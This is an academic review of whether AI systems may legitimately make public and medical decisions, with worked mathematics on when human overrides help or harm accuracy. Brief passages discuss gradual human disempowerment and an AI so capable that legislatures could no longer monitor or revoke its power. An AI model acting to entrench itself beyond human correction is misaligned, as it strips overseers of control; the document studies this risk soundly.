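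Estlund thinks that legitimacy depends partly on getting things right. Deciding elections by coin toss would be fair, since no one would have more influence than anyone else, and it would cost much less than campaigning. But nobody would accept it, so people must value more than fairness in democracy. He compares democracy to trial by jury. The verdict of a properly run trial binds the jailer even if the jury made a mistake, but it would not if juries convicted people at random. A legitimate procedure therefore has to be reasonably accurate, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. On this view, a human court could keep its authority over cases that a machine would decide better, as long as the court did much better than chance.

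Estlund's argument could also allow machines to have authority. He thinks democracy has authority because it is the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept. If every reasonable person came to accept AI judges, and they made fewer mistakes, his theory would seem to favour them. He has said that his famous question is not rhetorical. The economist Bryan Caplan had pointed out that majorities boss people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but added that some bosses can give a satisfactory answer to the question.

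In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that public decisions lose legitimacy if citizens cannot take part in them or understand them. He thinks government by algorithm, which he calls algocracy, threatens both participation and understanding, because some algorithms are secret and others are too complicated for people to follow. He modelled this argument on Estlund's argument about experts. Governments could resist the technology or look for ways to accommodate it, but he doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value.

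Citizens already take no direct part in most official decisions. Nobody votes on bail, and few patients could say how their hospital sets priorities. But citizens have some say over the rules and some chance of finding out how officials apply them. Danaher's argument is most convincing as a warning that people could lose both if the working rules end up inside models that neither voters nor their representatives can read.

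### Power that the public can check

Giving a human the final say does not remove this problem. American courts have used COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, to help judges decide whom to detain before trial, and the judges kept final authority. But Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, points out that Northpointe's chief executive gained a kind of power that nobody had held before. If he told his engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect detention decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, anyone who wanted that much influence had to go through the legislatures and the courts.

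Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that using power for good ends is normally not enough to justify it. The powerful must also stay within limits, follow fair procedures, and be the right people to hold the power, which he thinks depends on the community having authorised them. He rejects the view that competence alone gives someone the right to hold power.

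From this he derives a *publicity requirement*, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards. He imagines a state that does everything properly but in complete secrecy. Its citizens could not hold it to account, and they would not really be its equals, because a relationship of equals requires that people can tell whether others are treating them as equals. Lazar wants explanations to be given to the public at large, whereas Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person affected.

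A published scoring rule might meet the publicity requirement better than a judge who relies on hunches, so the requirement doesn't always favour humans. Even when a human signs the final order, the requirement counts against secret software and against models so complicated that their makers can't tell which factors affect the output.

If a system fails this test, the public may not notice. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that researchers often call an automated system legitimate because people accept it. Surveys can show whether people believe a system is legitimate, but the belief may be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron, for example, both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Automated systems are especially likely to escape scrutiny, because people stop questioning things they depend on every day and because numbers look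 objective.

Stone and Mittelstadt think it is also wrong to treat fairness or accuracy as proof of legitimacy. Legitimacy concerns whether someone should have a power at all, not how fairly they use it. A company could equalise its program's error rates across racial groups and still have no right to influence who goes to jail. But an employer who may already hire and fire people doesn't automatically need a new justification to do it with software. Automation needs one when it gives power to somebody new, as with Northpointe, or changes what existing decision-makers can do.

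They then try out the standard theories of what makes a state legitimate, and find that these fit automated systems badly:

- Consent rarely works, because the systems are opaque and people usually cannot refuse them. A defendant cannot opt out of a risk score, and can hardly agree to something he does not understand.
- *Public reason* theories look for principles that all reasonable citizens could endorse. In the version by John Rawls that Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, quote, the principles concern the essentials of a constitution. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such theories to leave many questions about automated systems unanswered. That seems right, since constitutional essentials are unlikely to settle how many points a missed court date should add to a risk score.
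- Democratic authorisation looks more promising to them, though they are cautious about it, and they stress that sometimes the right response is to abolish a system instead of trying to legitimate it.

Rubel and colleagues describe the philosopher Philip Pettit's test for legitimate power, which helps show what democratic control might achieve. Under this test, power is legitimate if people disappointed by a decision can regard it as just tough luck. A patient could perhaps see a low score that way if her representatives had approved the formula and could change it. She would find this harder if a software company had chosen the formula and would not tell her what was in it.

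### A chain that ends in a person

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that democratic control over the formula is not enough for some decisions. They develop the idea of a *non-delegable core*, proposed by Engin and Hand in 2025, which contains government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A decision seems to need only one of these features to qualify. The examples include bail, welfare and child protection. The liver scheme would presumably qualify too, since a transplant is irreversible.

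Engin and colleagues start from how authority traditionally worked. A civil servant acted for a minister, the minister answered to parliament, and parliament answered to the voters. Anyone who wanted to know who was responsible could follow the chain to a person who might lose her job. Engineers can make an algorithm *answerable*, in that they can log and inspect what it does. But Engin and colleagues think only a human can be *accountable*, because accountability means bearing responsibility and facing sanctions. If the chain ends in an algorithm, it "has not been traced to anyone". Adding a second AI to check the first makes the chain longer but still doesn't end it with a person. They therefore want a human who takes part in the decision itself, not one who supervises from a distance.

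The argument leaves open whether people decide better than machines. On this view, better machines make the problem worse, because the more capable a system becomes, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it, and deferring to it amounts to delegation. The example given is Robodebt, an Australian welfare-debt scheme in which officials gradually removed human review of the notices. It eventually took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that responsibility can get lost, but it doesn't illustrate the point about capability very well, because Robodebt relied on crude averaging and its flaw could be seen without superhuman insight.

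Engin and colleagues consider the objection that a decision made under rules is already a human one because people write the rules. They answer that core decisions are those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. This is true of decisions that need moral judgement that can't be specified, but it doesn't follow from the other features on their list, such as irreversibility. A transplant can't be reversed, yet the NHS chose a goal and a formula for allocating organs beforehand.

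Requiring a human decision-maker for the sake of accountability also raises a difficulty. Before automation, ministers answered for thousands of decisions they never saw, made by civil servants whom voters could not remove. It is unclear why a minister could answer for those decisions but not for a program's. One possible difference is that civil servants can refuse. An official who thinks an order is cruel or unlawful can object, resign or call a journalist, whereas a scoring program will process any case it is given. This is a good reason to keep people in the chain, but its strength depends on how often officials actually refuse.

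### When a legislature authorises the machine

Suppose a parliament passes a law that gives an AI system the final say over who gets a liver transplant. The law states the goal, requires published audits and lets parliament take the power back at any time. Because voters elected the parliament that chose the system, the system's authority appears to come from them.

Legislatures already hand power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law controls government agencies, which are more expert than Congress and the courts and may drift away from the purpose Congress gave them. People have much the same two worries about AI. The law deals with them in several ways:

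- Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
- Agencies have to consider the whole record of evidence and give the real reasons for what they did, not plausible ones they thought of afterwards.
- People whom a new rule would affect can comment on it before it takes effect.
- Judges who can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check whether it followed these procedures.

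Caputo is interested in AI systems that help govern AI, for instance by setting the thresholds at which a company must test its models for danger. He suggests that even there an accountable human might have to accept or reject the threshold, and that some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, may need much closer human control. But the procedures would suit an AI that allocates livers or benefits fairly well. A law that imposed them would satisfy Lazar's demand for authorisation and much of his demand for publicity. On Estlund's view, the law would bind people because a democratic procedure had produced it. Engin and colleagues would still object that no human made the individual decision. For decisions with a clear, checkable goal, the legislature's reply seems stronger than their objection.

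A legislator might still have good reasons to hesitate before voting for such a law. One is that parliament might not be able to take the power back. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to central banks and courts works because legislatures can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and revoke their powers. If an AI were far more capable than the people overseeing it, it might understand them much better than they understood it. The liver score poses no such danger, since statisticians could replace it. But a general system that ran a whole benefits agency might be very hard to do without once the experienced staff had been gone for years, even if parliament could easily repeal the law.

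The law also has to come from the right legislature. Engin and colleagues note that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data-protection and medical-device rules for any AI those services use. The people who live under a system may have had no vote on it, in which case democratic authorisation gives them little reason to accept it. Asylum seekers, for example, usually cannot vote in the country that decides their claims, so a majority could impose on them a machine that it would never accept for itself.

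### Predicting an election

A bolder proposal would do without the legislature. An AI that knew people's values well enough could decide for them by working out what they would choose. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, discuss a version in which an AI picks the questions that scientists should study. They grant that the AI might know people's values perfectly, but compare the proposal to replacing an election with a flawless forecast of the winner. They argue that the forecast could not substitute for the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who debated and cast their ballots.

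They add that people partly form their values by arguing about what to do, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. This makes the proposal look unstable as well as illegitimate, because if the announcement replaced the campaign, people would stop having the arguments whose outcome the AI was supposed to predict.

The analogy works best for decisions that get their authority from people's participation. It doesn't fit a diagnosis, because votes don't affect whether a tumour is malignant. A jury trial is closer to an election. Even if a program could predict every verdict, many people would think it wrong to imprison a defendant without a trial. On Estlund's account, this is because a verdict binds people by virtue of the procedure that produced it. Choosing the liver scheme's goal looks like a decision for citizens, but ranking patients by that goal does not. Heidari and Mohseni would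 similarly let AI propose research priorities and make many routine choices, as long as people set the standards and keep real authority to reject its proposals.

It is less clear whether the public would also choose *better* goals than experts. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the case for letting everyone affected decide which values an AI should follow. Part of that case rests on Condorcet's jury theorem about majority voting. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But voters influence one another, and they may be worse than chance on some questions. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so people who favour voting because nobody can be sure there is one cannot easily rely on it. The theorem could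 also be used to support decisions by a panel of experts.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the idea that voting prevents illegitimate coercion. If people knew the correct values for certain, they could justify the system by building those values into it. Since reasonable people disagree about values, the system needs another justification, and giving everyone a say might provide one. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough by itself, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

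### Institutions that stop needing people

A legislature could authorise many AI systems, each for good reasons, and in doing so give up people's influence over institutions without ever voting to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Institutions serve people partly because people control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Governments need workers to tax and officials to carry out policy, and companies need employees.

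If AI can do people's work more cheaply, fewer people will be needed. Their votes may also count for less as AI shapes what they read and believe and as money moves to the owners of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and culture, and both influence the economy. People could permanently lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under, even if no AI rebels and no government intends it. Some oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because rulers funded by oil have less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

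This argument holds even if every system decides more accurately than the person it replaced, but it is a prediction and could be wrong. Governments in many countries look after pensioners, who do little paid work, largely because pensioners vote and have families who care about them. Democratic control might survive a fall in the demand for labour if people used it early enough. Engin and colleagues explain that timing matters because a benefits or policing system that becomes part of the public infrastructure can narrow the choices of later voters, who never agreed to it and cannot easily remove it.

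Giving humans the final say over individual decisions would only partly protect the public's leverage over institutions, because an official who approves whatever appears on her screen adds very little to it. The public has leverage when institutions need people who understand the work and could refuse to do it, or could carry on if someone switched the system off. This argument supports keeping skilled staff across a government more than it supports requiring a human signature on each file. It is also a weak objection to any one hospital's liver algorithm, which has almost no effect on the public's overall leverage.

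### Accuracy against legitimacy

Suppose a human panel allocates livers legitimately but less well than the software, so that ten more patients in every thousand die. Those patients have claims too, and might fairly ask why the public's interest in having a human decide should outweigh their lives.

Some philosophers see no conflict between legitimacy and accuracy. Lazar cites Richard Arneson for the view that the right to exercise power depends on using it well, so the more accurate decision-maker has the better claim to it. Raz's theory gives a similar answer wherever his independence condition is met. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, reports a subtler argument from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but he thinks incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. Brennan was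 writing about uninformed voters, but a defendant could say much the same about a careless judge. That wouldn't be enough to justify giving the decision to a machine, because a better judge might also solve the problem.

Lazar thinks there is always some reason to respect legitimacy, and that this reason usually prevails but can be overridden when a task is morally important enough. He has in mind cases where the authorised people are set on something gravely wrong and the only way to do right is to act without authority. A slightly more accurate bail program would fall far short of this standard, but a system that prevented thousands of deaths might meet it. Heidari and Mohseni would also let urgency prevail in extreme cases. They point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they admit that their arguments for human-led science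 don't remove its drawbacks.

Engin and colleagues hold that no gain in accuracy can justify delegating a core decision to AI, because greater accuracy does not make anyone answerable for the decision. They also say that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would materially improve people's lives, so they want humans and machines to work together. This avoids a conflict between the two claims only if a human with the AI's help does about as well as the AI alone. If the human does worse, Engin and colleagues still need to justify the worse results to the people affected, such as patients.

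Stone and Mittelstadt want legitimacy assessed before any discussion of benefits, because starting with the benefits tends to favour whoever already has power. That order is sensible, but it doesn't show that the benefits could never be large enough.

An absolute ban is hard to defend in extreme cases, since it would require a hospital to keep its human panel even if the panel lost half the patients the software would have saved. On Estlund's view, a panel that bad might have lost its legitimacy anyway. Cases where the software is only moderately more accurate are harder, and societies do sometimes accept less accuracy for the sake of something else. For example, courts may exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, so some guilty people go free. But that rule protects the defendant, whereas a less accurate judge may keep him in jail needlessly.

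A community could vote on how much accuracy to give up to keep decisions in human hands, which seems better than leaving it to philosophers or software companies. But few people ever need a liver, so the majority would mostly be sacrificing other people's lives. Letting each patient choose between a human and a machine would avoid this problem for a diagnosis, because she bears the consequences of her own choice. It would not work for livers, because one patient's preference for a less accurate panel could deprive another patient of a transplant.

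## Formal conditions for a performance gain from human involvement

A community that keeps humans in charge doesn't always lose accuracy. The outcome depends on how well the human judges the cases where she and the machine disagree, and fairly simple mathematics shows how good her judgement must be to avoid a loss.

### Corrective and harmful overrides

Suppose an AI and a doctor answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. The AI alone gets 900 right and the doctor alone gets 800 right. Now the doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Whenever she accepts its answer, the result is the same as it would have been without her. She can change the score only by *overriding* the AI, which means deciding against its recommendation. An override is corrective if the AI was wrong and harmful if the AI was right, so

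$$\text{team's correct answers} = \text{AI's correct answers} + \text{corrective overrides} - \text{harmful overrides}$$

A human-AI team outperforms the AI alone only if the human's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, an AI alone gets 900 right and a doctor alone gets 800 right. If the doctor has the final say, and corrects 30 of the AI's errors but spoils 50 of its correct answers, the team gets 880 right. A study that compared doctors with and without the AI would report a success, because the team got 80 more cases right than the doctor did alone. But letting the doctor decide also led to 20 more errors than the AI made alone.

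This doctor doesn't seem careless. She catches nearly a third of the AI's errors and leaves more than 94% of its correct answers alone. She lowers the score because the correct answers outnumber the errors by nine to one, which gives her far more chances to do harm than good. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors, she breaks even when the share *s* of correct answers that she spoils is

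$$s = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{a}$$

With *a* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.3, she can spoil about 3.3% of the correct answers, or 30 cases. If a better AI is right 98% of the time, she has only 20 errors to find. Correcting 30% of them gains 6 cases, so she breaks even if she spoils 6 of the 980 correct answers, about 0.6%. She now has to be more than five times as careful just to do no harm. (This assumes that she still catches 30% of the errors. The ones that remain in a better system may be those that everybody finds hard, in which case she would catch fewer.)

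The doctor's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how often she will want to override the AI. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will be right in 80 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 180 of the 900 that it gets right. She will therefore disagree with the AI 260 times and be right in 80 of those cases. The AI alone gets 900 cases right, and that total would fall to 800 if she always overrode it when they disagreed, or rise to 980 if she always knew which of them was right. If the AI were 98% accurate, she would disagree with it 212 times and be right in only 16 of those cases. Her correct disagreements could improve on the AI's decisions, but she has to distinguish them from a larger number of her own mistakes.

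The arithmetic also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the 30 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 50 harmful overrides were false alarms, the doctor may have done more good than harm. Counting a missed cancer as five times as bad as a false alarm gives 150 points gained and 50 lost. The condition still applies, but to weighted totals that depend on somebody's choice of weights.

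### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the best-known case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula that is usually right predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the man has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to account for them.

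Human authority is useful where "broken-leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, are common. But people also see such exceptions where there are none. The website CogSci Summaries quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, who wrote in 1989 that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and that relying on the formula alone gave better results overall. A doctor may remember the patient whose unusual history the computer missed, and forget the five whose history seemed just as unusual but made no difference. The existence of broken-leg cases shows only that some corrective overrides are possible. A doctor must also recognise real exceptions more often than she imagines false ones.

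### Reliance patterns and the dominance trap

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this idea into theorems. They record whether the human's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right, and they call the eight possible combinations *reliance patterns*. In one pattern, a doctor is right at first and rejects wrong advice from the AI; in another, she is wrong at first and rejects correct advice.

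Suppose the final decision follows the human and the AI whenever they agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the human, the team achieves complementarity exactly when people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. This is the override condition again, which they call Human Correction. If the human is more accurate, complementarity requires that people who change their minds to follow the AI are usually right to do so.

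They then apply the theory to seven medical data sets. In each one, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final diagnosis. Adding up the published patterns gives the number of overrides of each type:

| Task | Clinicians' first answer | AI alone | Clinicians' final answer | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
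| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The clinicians improved with the AI's help in all seven cases in the table, but they outperformed the AI alone in only three. In those three, they were already more accurate than the AI without its help, though only slightly for the X-rays. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and their overrides made the combined result less accurate than the AI alone.

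Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap*. They suggest that a very good AI can discourage people from stepping in, so that they stop catching its errors. That may well happen in hospitals, but these figures don't show it. In the four failures, clinicians who started out right kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, which was a success. The four failures happened mostly because clinicians stuck to their own wrong answers. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 16% of the knee cases and in no more than 41% of cases in the other three.

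Having to write down a diagnosis first may have made people more attached to it, while those who see the AI's answer first might defer to it too much. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not have resembled those of a real one. Still, doctors' overrides can come to reduce accuracy even if doctors remain just as vigilant. As the AI improves, a doctor who behaves exactly as before has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to replace with wrong ones.

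### Why no simple formula solves the problem

A hospital might try to avoid bad overrides by having a fixed formula make the final decision instead of the doctor. The doctor and the AI could each estimate the probability that the patient is ill, and the formula would combine the two estimates. Averaging them seems sensible, as does using the more confident one.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any formula that really combines a doctor's and a model's predictions will in some situations be less accurate than both. They assume that both parties are *calibrated*, so that of all the patients to whom the doctor gives a 40% chance of being ill, 40% really are ill. This assumption is generous, since real doctors and models often fall short of it. They also set a low standard for the formula, which is that it should never be less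 accurate than the *worse* of the two parties. With one exception, only formulas that always follow the same party meet it.

Their proof contains a recipe for building such situations. The following example uses it for 34 patients, where each party calls a patient ill if the probability is above 50%:

| Number of patients | Really ill? | Doctor | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% | 60% |
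| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Alone, the doctor and the AI each make 5 errors. Averaging their estimates leads to 6 errors, because all 6 healthy patients are classified as ill, and trusting whichever of the two is more confident gives the same result. The doctor's 80% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but badly wrong for those the AI puts at 40%.

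Someone who had kept records of both opinions and the patients' outcomes could do much better. She would notice that whenever one party gives 40% and the other 80%, the patient turns out to be healthy. A formula that used this fact would make no errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration depends on knowing how the two parties' opinions jointly relate to the truth, not just how reliable each party is alone.

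The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Following it is then always safe, because calibration at those values means never being wrong. One party could therefore decide every case unless the other stepped in to fix an obvious mistake, and either party could be the human. The exception is narrower in practice than it sounds, because 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee and a party can feel certain and still be wrong.

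The theorem is about guarantees, so combining opinions by averaging may still work well in most real hospitals. The result applies only to yes-or-no questions scored as right or wrong. If the score is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, averaging is never worse than the worse party. The theorem is also limited to formulas that use only the two probabilities. A doctor who knows why the AI gave its answer, for example that it relied on week-old data, already has some joint information.

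### Different strengths

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) derives conditions for complementarity. It divides cases into types and assumes that the team's average error on each type lies between the human's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is then impossible if one party is better on every type, or if the human gives the algorithm the same weight every time, whatever that weight is.

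Their example uses a scale of disease severity from 0 to 5, on which doctors alone are off by an average of 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. The doctors give the algorithm's judgment 75% of the weight for the type it judges better than they do, and give their own judgment 75% for the other type. In one version, the doctors' error is 1.0 and the algorithm's 0.35 on the first type, and 0.5 and 0.65 on the second. The team's error is then about 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In another version, the doctors and the algorithm differ more on each type, with errors of 1.15 and 0.2 on the first and 0.35 and 0.8 on the second. The averages and weights are the same, but the team's error falls to 0.45, which is lower than either the doctors' or the algorithm's alone.

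The general condition, when the algorithm is the more accurate overall, is

$$(H - A)\cdot \mathbb{E}[w] < \text{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a - \delta_h)$$

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and *w* is the weight the final decision gives to the human. The two δ terms measure how much worse than usual the algorithm and the human are on a given type of case. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the human, who is less accurate on average, and it is 0.125 in both versions. The right side is the error avoided by relying on the human in the right cases. It is 0.1 when the human and the algorithm have similar strengths and 0.175 when their strengths differ more, so only the second team outperforms the algorithm alone.

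On fairness, Donahue and colleagues state in their summary that complementarity always makes at least one group worse off than under the human alone, but they prove only the slightly weaker claim that not every group can gain. In the successful team, the error for patients of the type that doctors judge well rises from 0.35 without the algorithm to 0.46 with it. If the hospital instead sent each type of patient entirely to whichever party judged that type better, neither type would be worse off, and the average error would fall to 0.275. The harm comes from blending the two opinions in cases where only one should have been used.

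It helps if the human and the AI make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't yet know how good the AI is. She can easily compare its answers with her own, but finding out the truth is expensive, as for a scientist who would have to run each experiment. They ask when she can be sure of doing better with the AI than by herself. This is augmentation, and it doesn't require doing better than the AI alone. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when the AI is good enough, and her judgement poor enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation.

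They then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean they always erred together. On predicting the results of social science experiments, it was 0.22. They also tried telling the model to correct for human mistakes or to reason differently from people, but only one attempt, on one of the data sets, made the correlation negative. The overlap in errors isn't very surprising, because these models learned largely from human writing. But it suggests that hospitals and agencies can't simply assume that an AI will avoid the mistakes their staff make.

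### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if the AI does know something new, people may use it badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate these two problems. The *marginal value* of the AI is how much it would reduce a person's errors if she combined its information with her own perfectly. Her actual gain is the marginal value minus a penalty for using the AI imperfectly:

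$$\text{gain from AI help} = \text{marginal value of AI} - \text{cost of misuse}$$

If the penalty is larger, the AI makes her worse, even though it gave her useful information.

How much an AI adds to a human's judgment can be very different from how well it performs alone. Consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and they use separate evidence. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient and flag it, the chance is 83%, which can be enough. But a highly accurate AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert and picks up the same features may add almost nothing.

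Amin and colleagues measure this redundancy by the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI relies on nine facts about a patient and the doctor knows six of them, the overlap is two thirds. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as newer systems use the same pool of data, because each system picks up facts the person knows and facts the person doesn't know in about the same proportion. New cameras or sensors could change the overlap.

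The misuse they study is double-counting. A doctor sees a worrying blood test and suspects a disease. The AI, which has seen the same blood test, also suspects it. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes too confident. Economists call the mistake *correlation neglect*, and earlier experiments, including one with radiologists, have found people making it. In the model, a person who double-counts but is otherwise rational has an average squared error of

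$$L = \frac{1}{P}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda q}{P}\right)$$

where λ is the overlap, *q* is the *precision* of the AI's information, and *P* adds up three precisions: that of what everybody knows beforehand, that of the human's own information, and *q*. A precision measures how closely some information pins down the truth. The fraction inside the brackets is the penalty for overlap. Setting the first two precisions to 1 and the overlap to two thirds gives these errors:

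| AI's precision | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 | Human alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | Human with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | AI alone |

A weak AI does harm here because it mostly repeats what the doctor already knows, and she treats the repetition as added support. An AI about as good as she is helps her, and the two together beat either alone. A better AI does best without her. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When it is very high (above three quarters, with these numbers), combining the two never beats the better one alone, so the best arrangement switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone once the AI becomes more accurate.

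Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. They also show that a person who used the AI perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so in their model the only reason to automate is that people use the AI imperfectly. Training people to ask what the AI has already taken into account would therefore delay automation, and so would building systems that focus on what people tend to miss.

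Both halves of this conclusion need qualifying. The AI in the model can improve only until it has used all the data available to it. If doctors learn a great deal from examining patients that is never recorded, the AI may run out of data before it is good enough to replace them, and then automation would never be best. The gain from using the AI perfectly may also be too small for most hospitals to pay for a specialist's time. At a precision of 1.4, a person who made no mistakes in combining the evidence would have an error of 0.415, compared with 0.417 for the AI alone.

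### Useful input without the last word

Even a doctor who adds something valuable doesn't necessarily need the final decision.

In the example of the 1,000 cases, the hospital might find from its records that the AI does poorly on patients who have got much worse since their last blood test. There are 60 of these patients, and the AI is right about only 30 of them, while the doctor is right about 45. A rule could send those 60 cases to the doctor and leave the other 940 to the AI, which gets 870 of them right. The total would be 915 correct, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for the doctor alone. This is complementarity, even though the doctor has no say in 940 cases. When she could override the AI in any case, the team got 880 right. Her knowledge was valuable under both arrangements, but her unlimited authority led to 20 fewer correct answers than the AI gave alone.

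A method called *learning to defer* trains an AI system to decide the cases where it is likely to do better than a human and to pass the rest to the human. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the human's decision and the true answer. Campagner and colleagues contrast this with the usual approach, in which a person weighs two opinions about the same case. With deferral, only one party decides each case, so nobody combines a good judgement with a bad one or counts the same evidence twice.

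The doctor might not need to decide even the 60 difficult cases. She could examine those patients and record what had changed, and the AI could take her findings into account. If it used them as well as she does, it would also get 915.

The best performance argument for a general power to override is that nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that would make an AI's decision wrong. A rule based on past records will miss a problem that has never come up before, and so may an AI that has learned when to defer. A doctor who can step in at any time might catch it, but this advantage has to be weighed against the times she steps in for no good reason. A hospital could try to keep most of the advantage by allowing an override only if she names a relevant fact that the AI didn't have. The hospital would have to measure whether this requirement stops more harmful overrides than corrective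 ones.

Deferral also has weaknesses. It needs the joint records that Peng and colleagues describe, and these go out of date whenever the hospital replaces the AI or its staff change. Without such records, though, nobody knows whether the doctor's overrides help either. A hospital with a new system might reasonably let doctors override it freely for a few months, record every override and its outcome, and then allow overrides only in the kinds of case where they helped.

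Athey, Bryan and Gans's argument about effort also applies here. A doctor who sees only the 60 unusual patients in every thousand may become worse at judging ordinary ones, and may stop looking for the facts that made her useful. This could justify leaving her more decisions than the records alone would support, though regular practice on cases that the AI will decide might serve the same purpose.

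None of this will persuade someone who thinks the patient has a right to a human decision, since a rule that gets 915 cases right still leaves 940 people without one. But anyone who defends human authority on grounds of performance needs to know how many overrides corrected errors and how many introduced them. Counting each kind of override requires knowing the right answer in each case. That is straightforward for a fracture but much harder for a defendant kept in jail, because no one can observe whether he would have missed his trial if released.

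## Allocation decisions and the limits of measured performance

People who agree on all the facts, including every patient's outcome, can still disagree about whether a kidney should go to the patient who will live longest with it or to the one who has waited longest. The complementarity test counts errors, so nobody can apply it to a decision like this until someone has said what the right choice is.

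### Prediction and value choice

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who match it. Anna would gain 20 years of life and has waited 2 years. Ben would gain 12 years and has waited 7. The hospital has to predict how long each would live, and it also has to make a value judgment about how much survival should count against waiting time, age or need. If a year of waiting counts as much as a year of survival, Anna scores 22 and Ben 19, so Anna gets the kidney. If a year of waiting counts double, Ben gets it with 26 to Anna's 24.

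Doctors can check the predictions, at least on average, by following many patients for years, but no later event would show whether the weight on waiting time should have been one or two. Researchers could test the whole decision if they fixed the weight first, but they would then be counting a doctor's greater concern for waiting time as an error.

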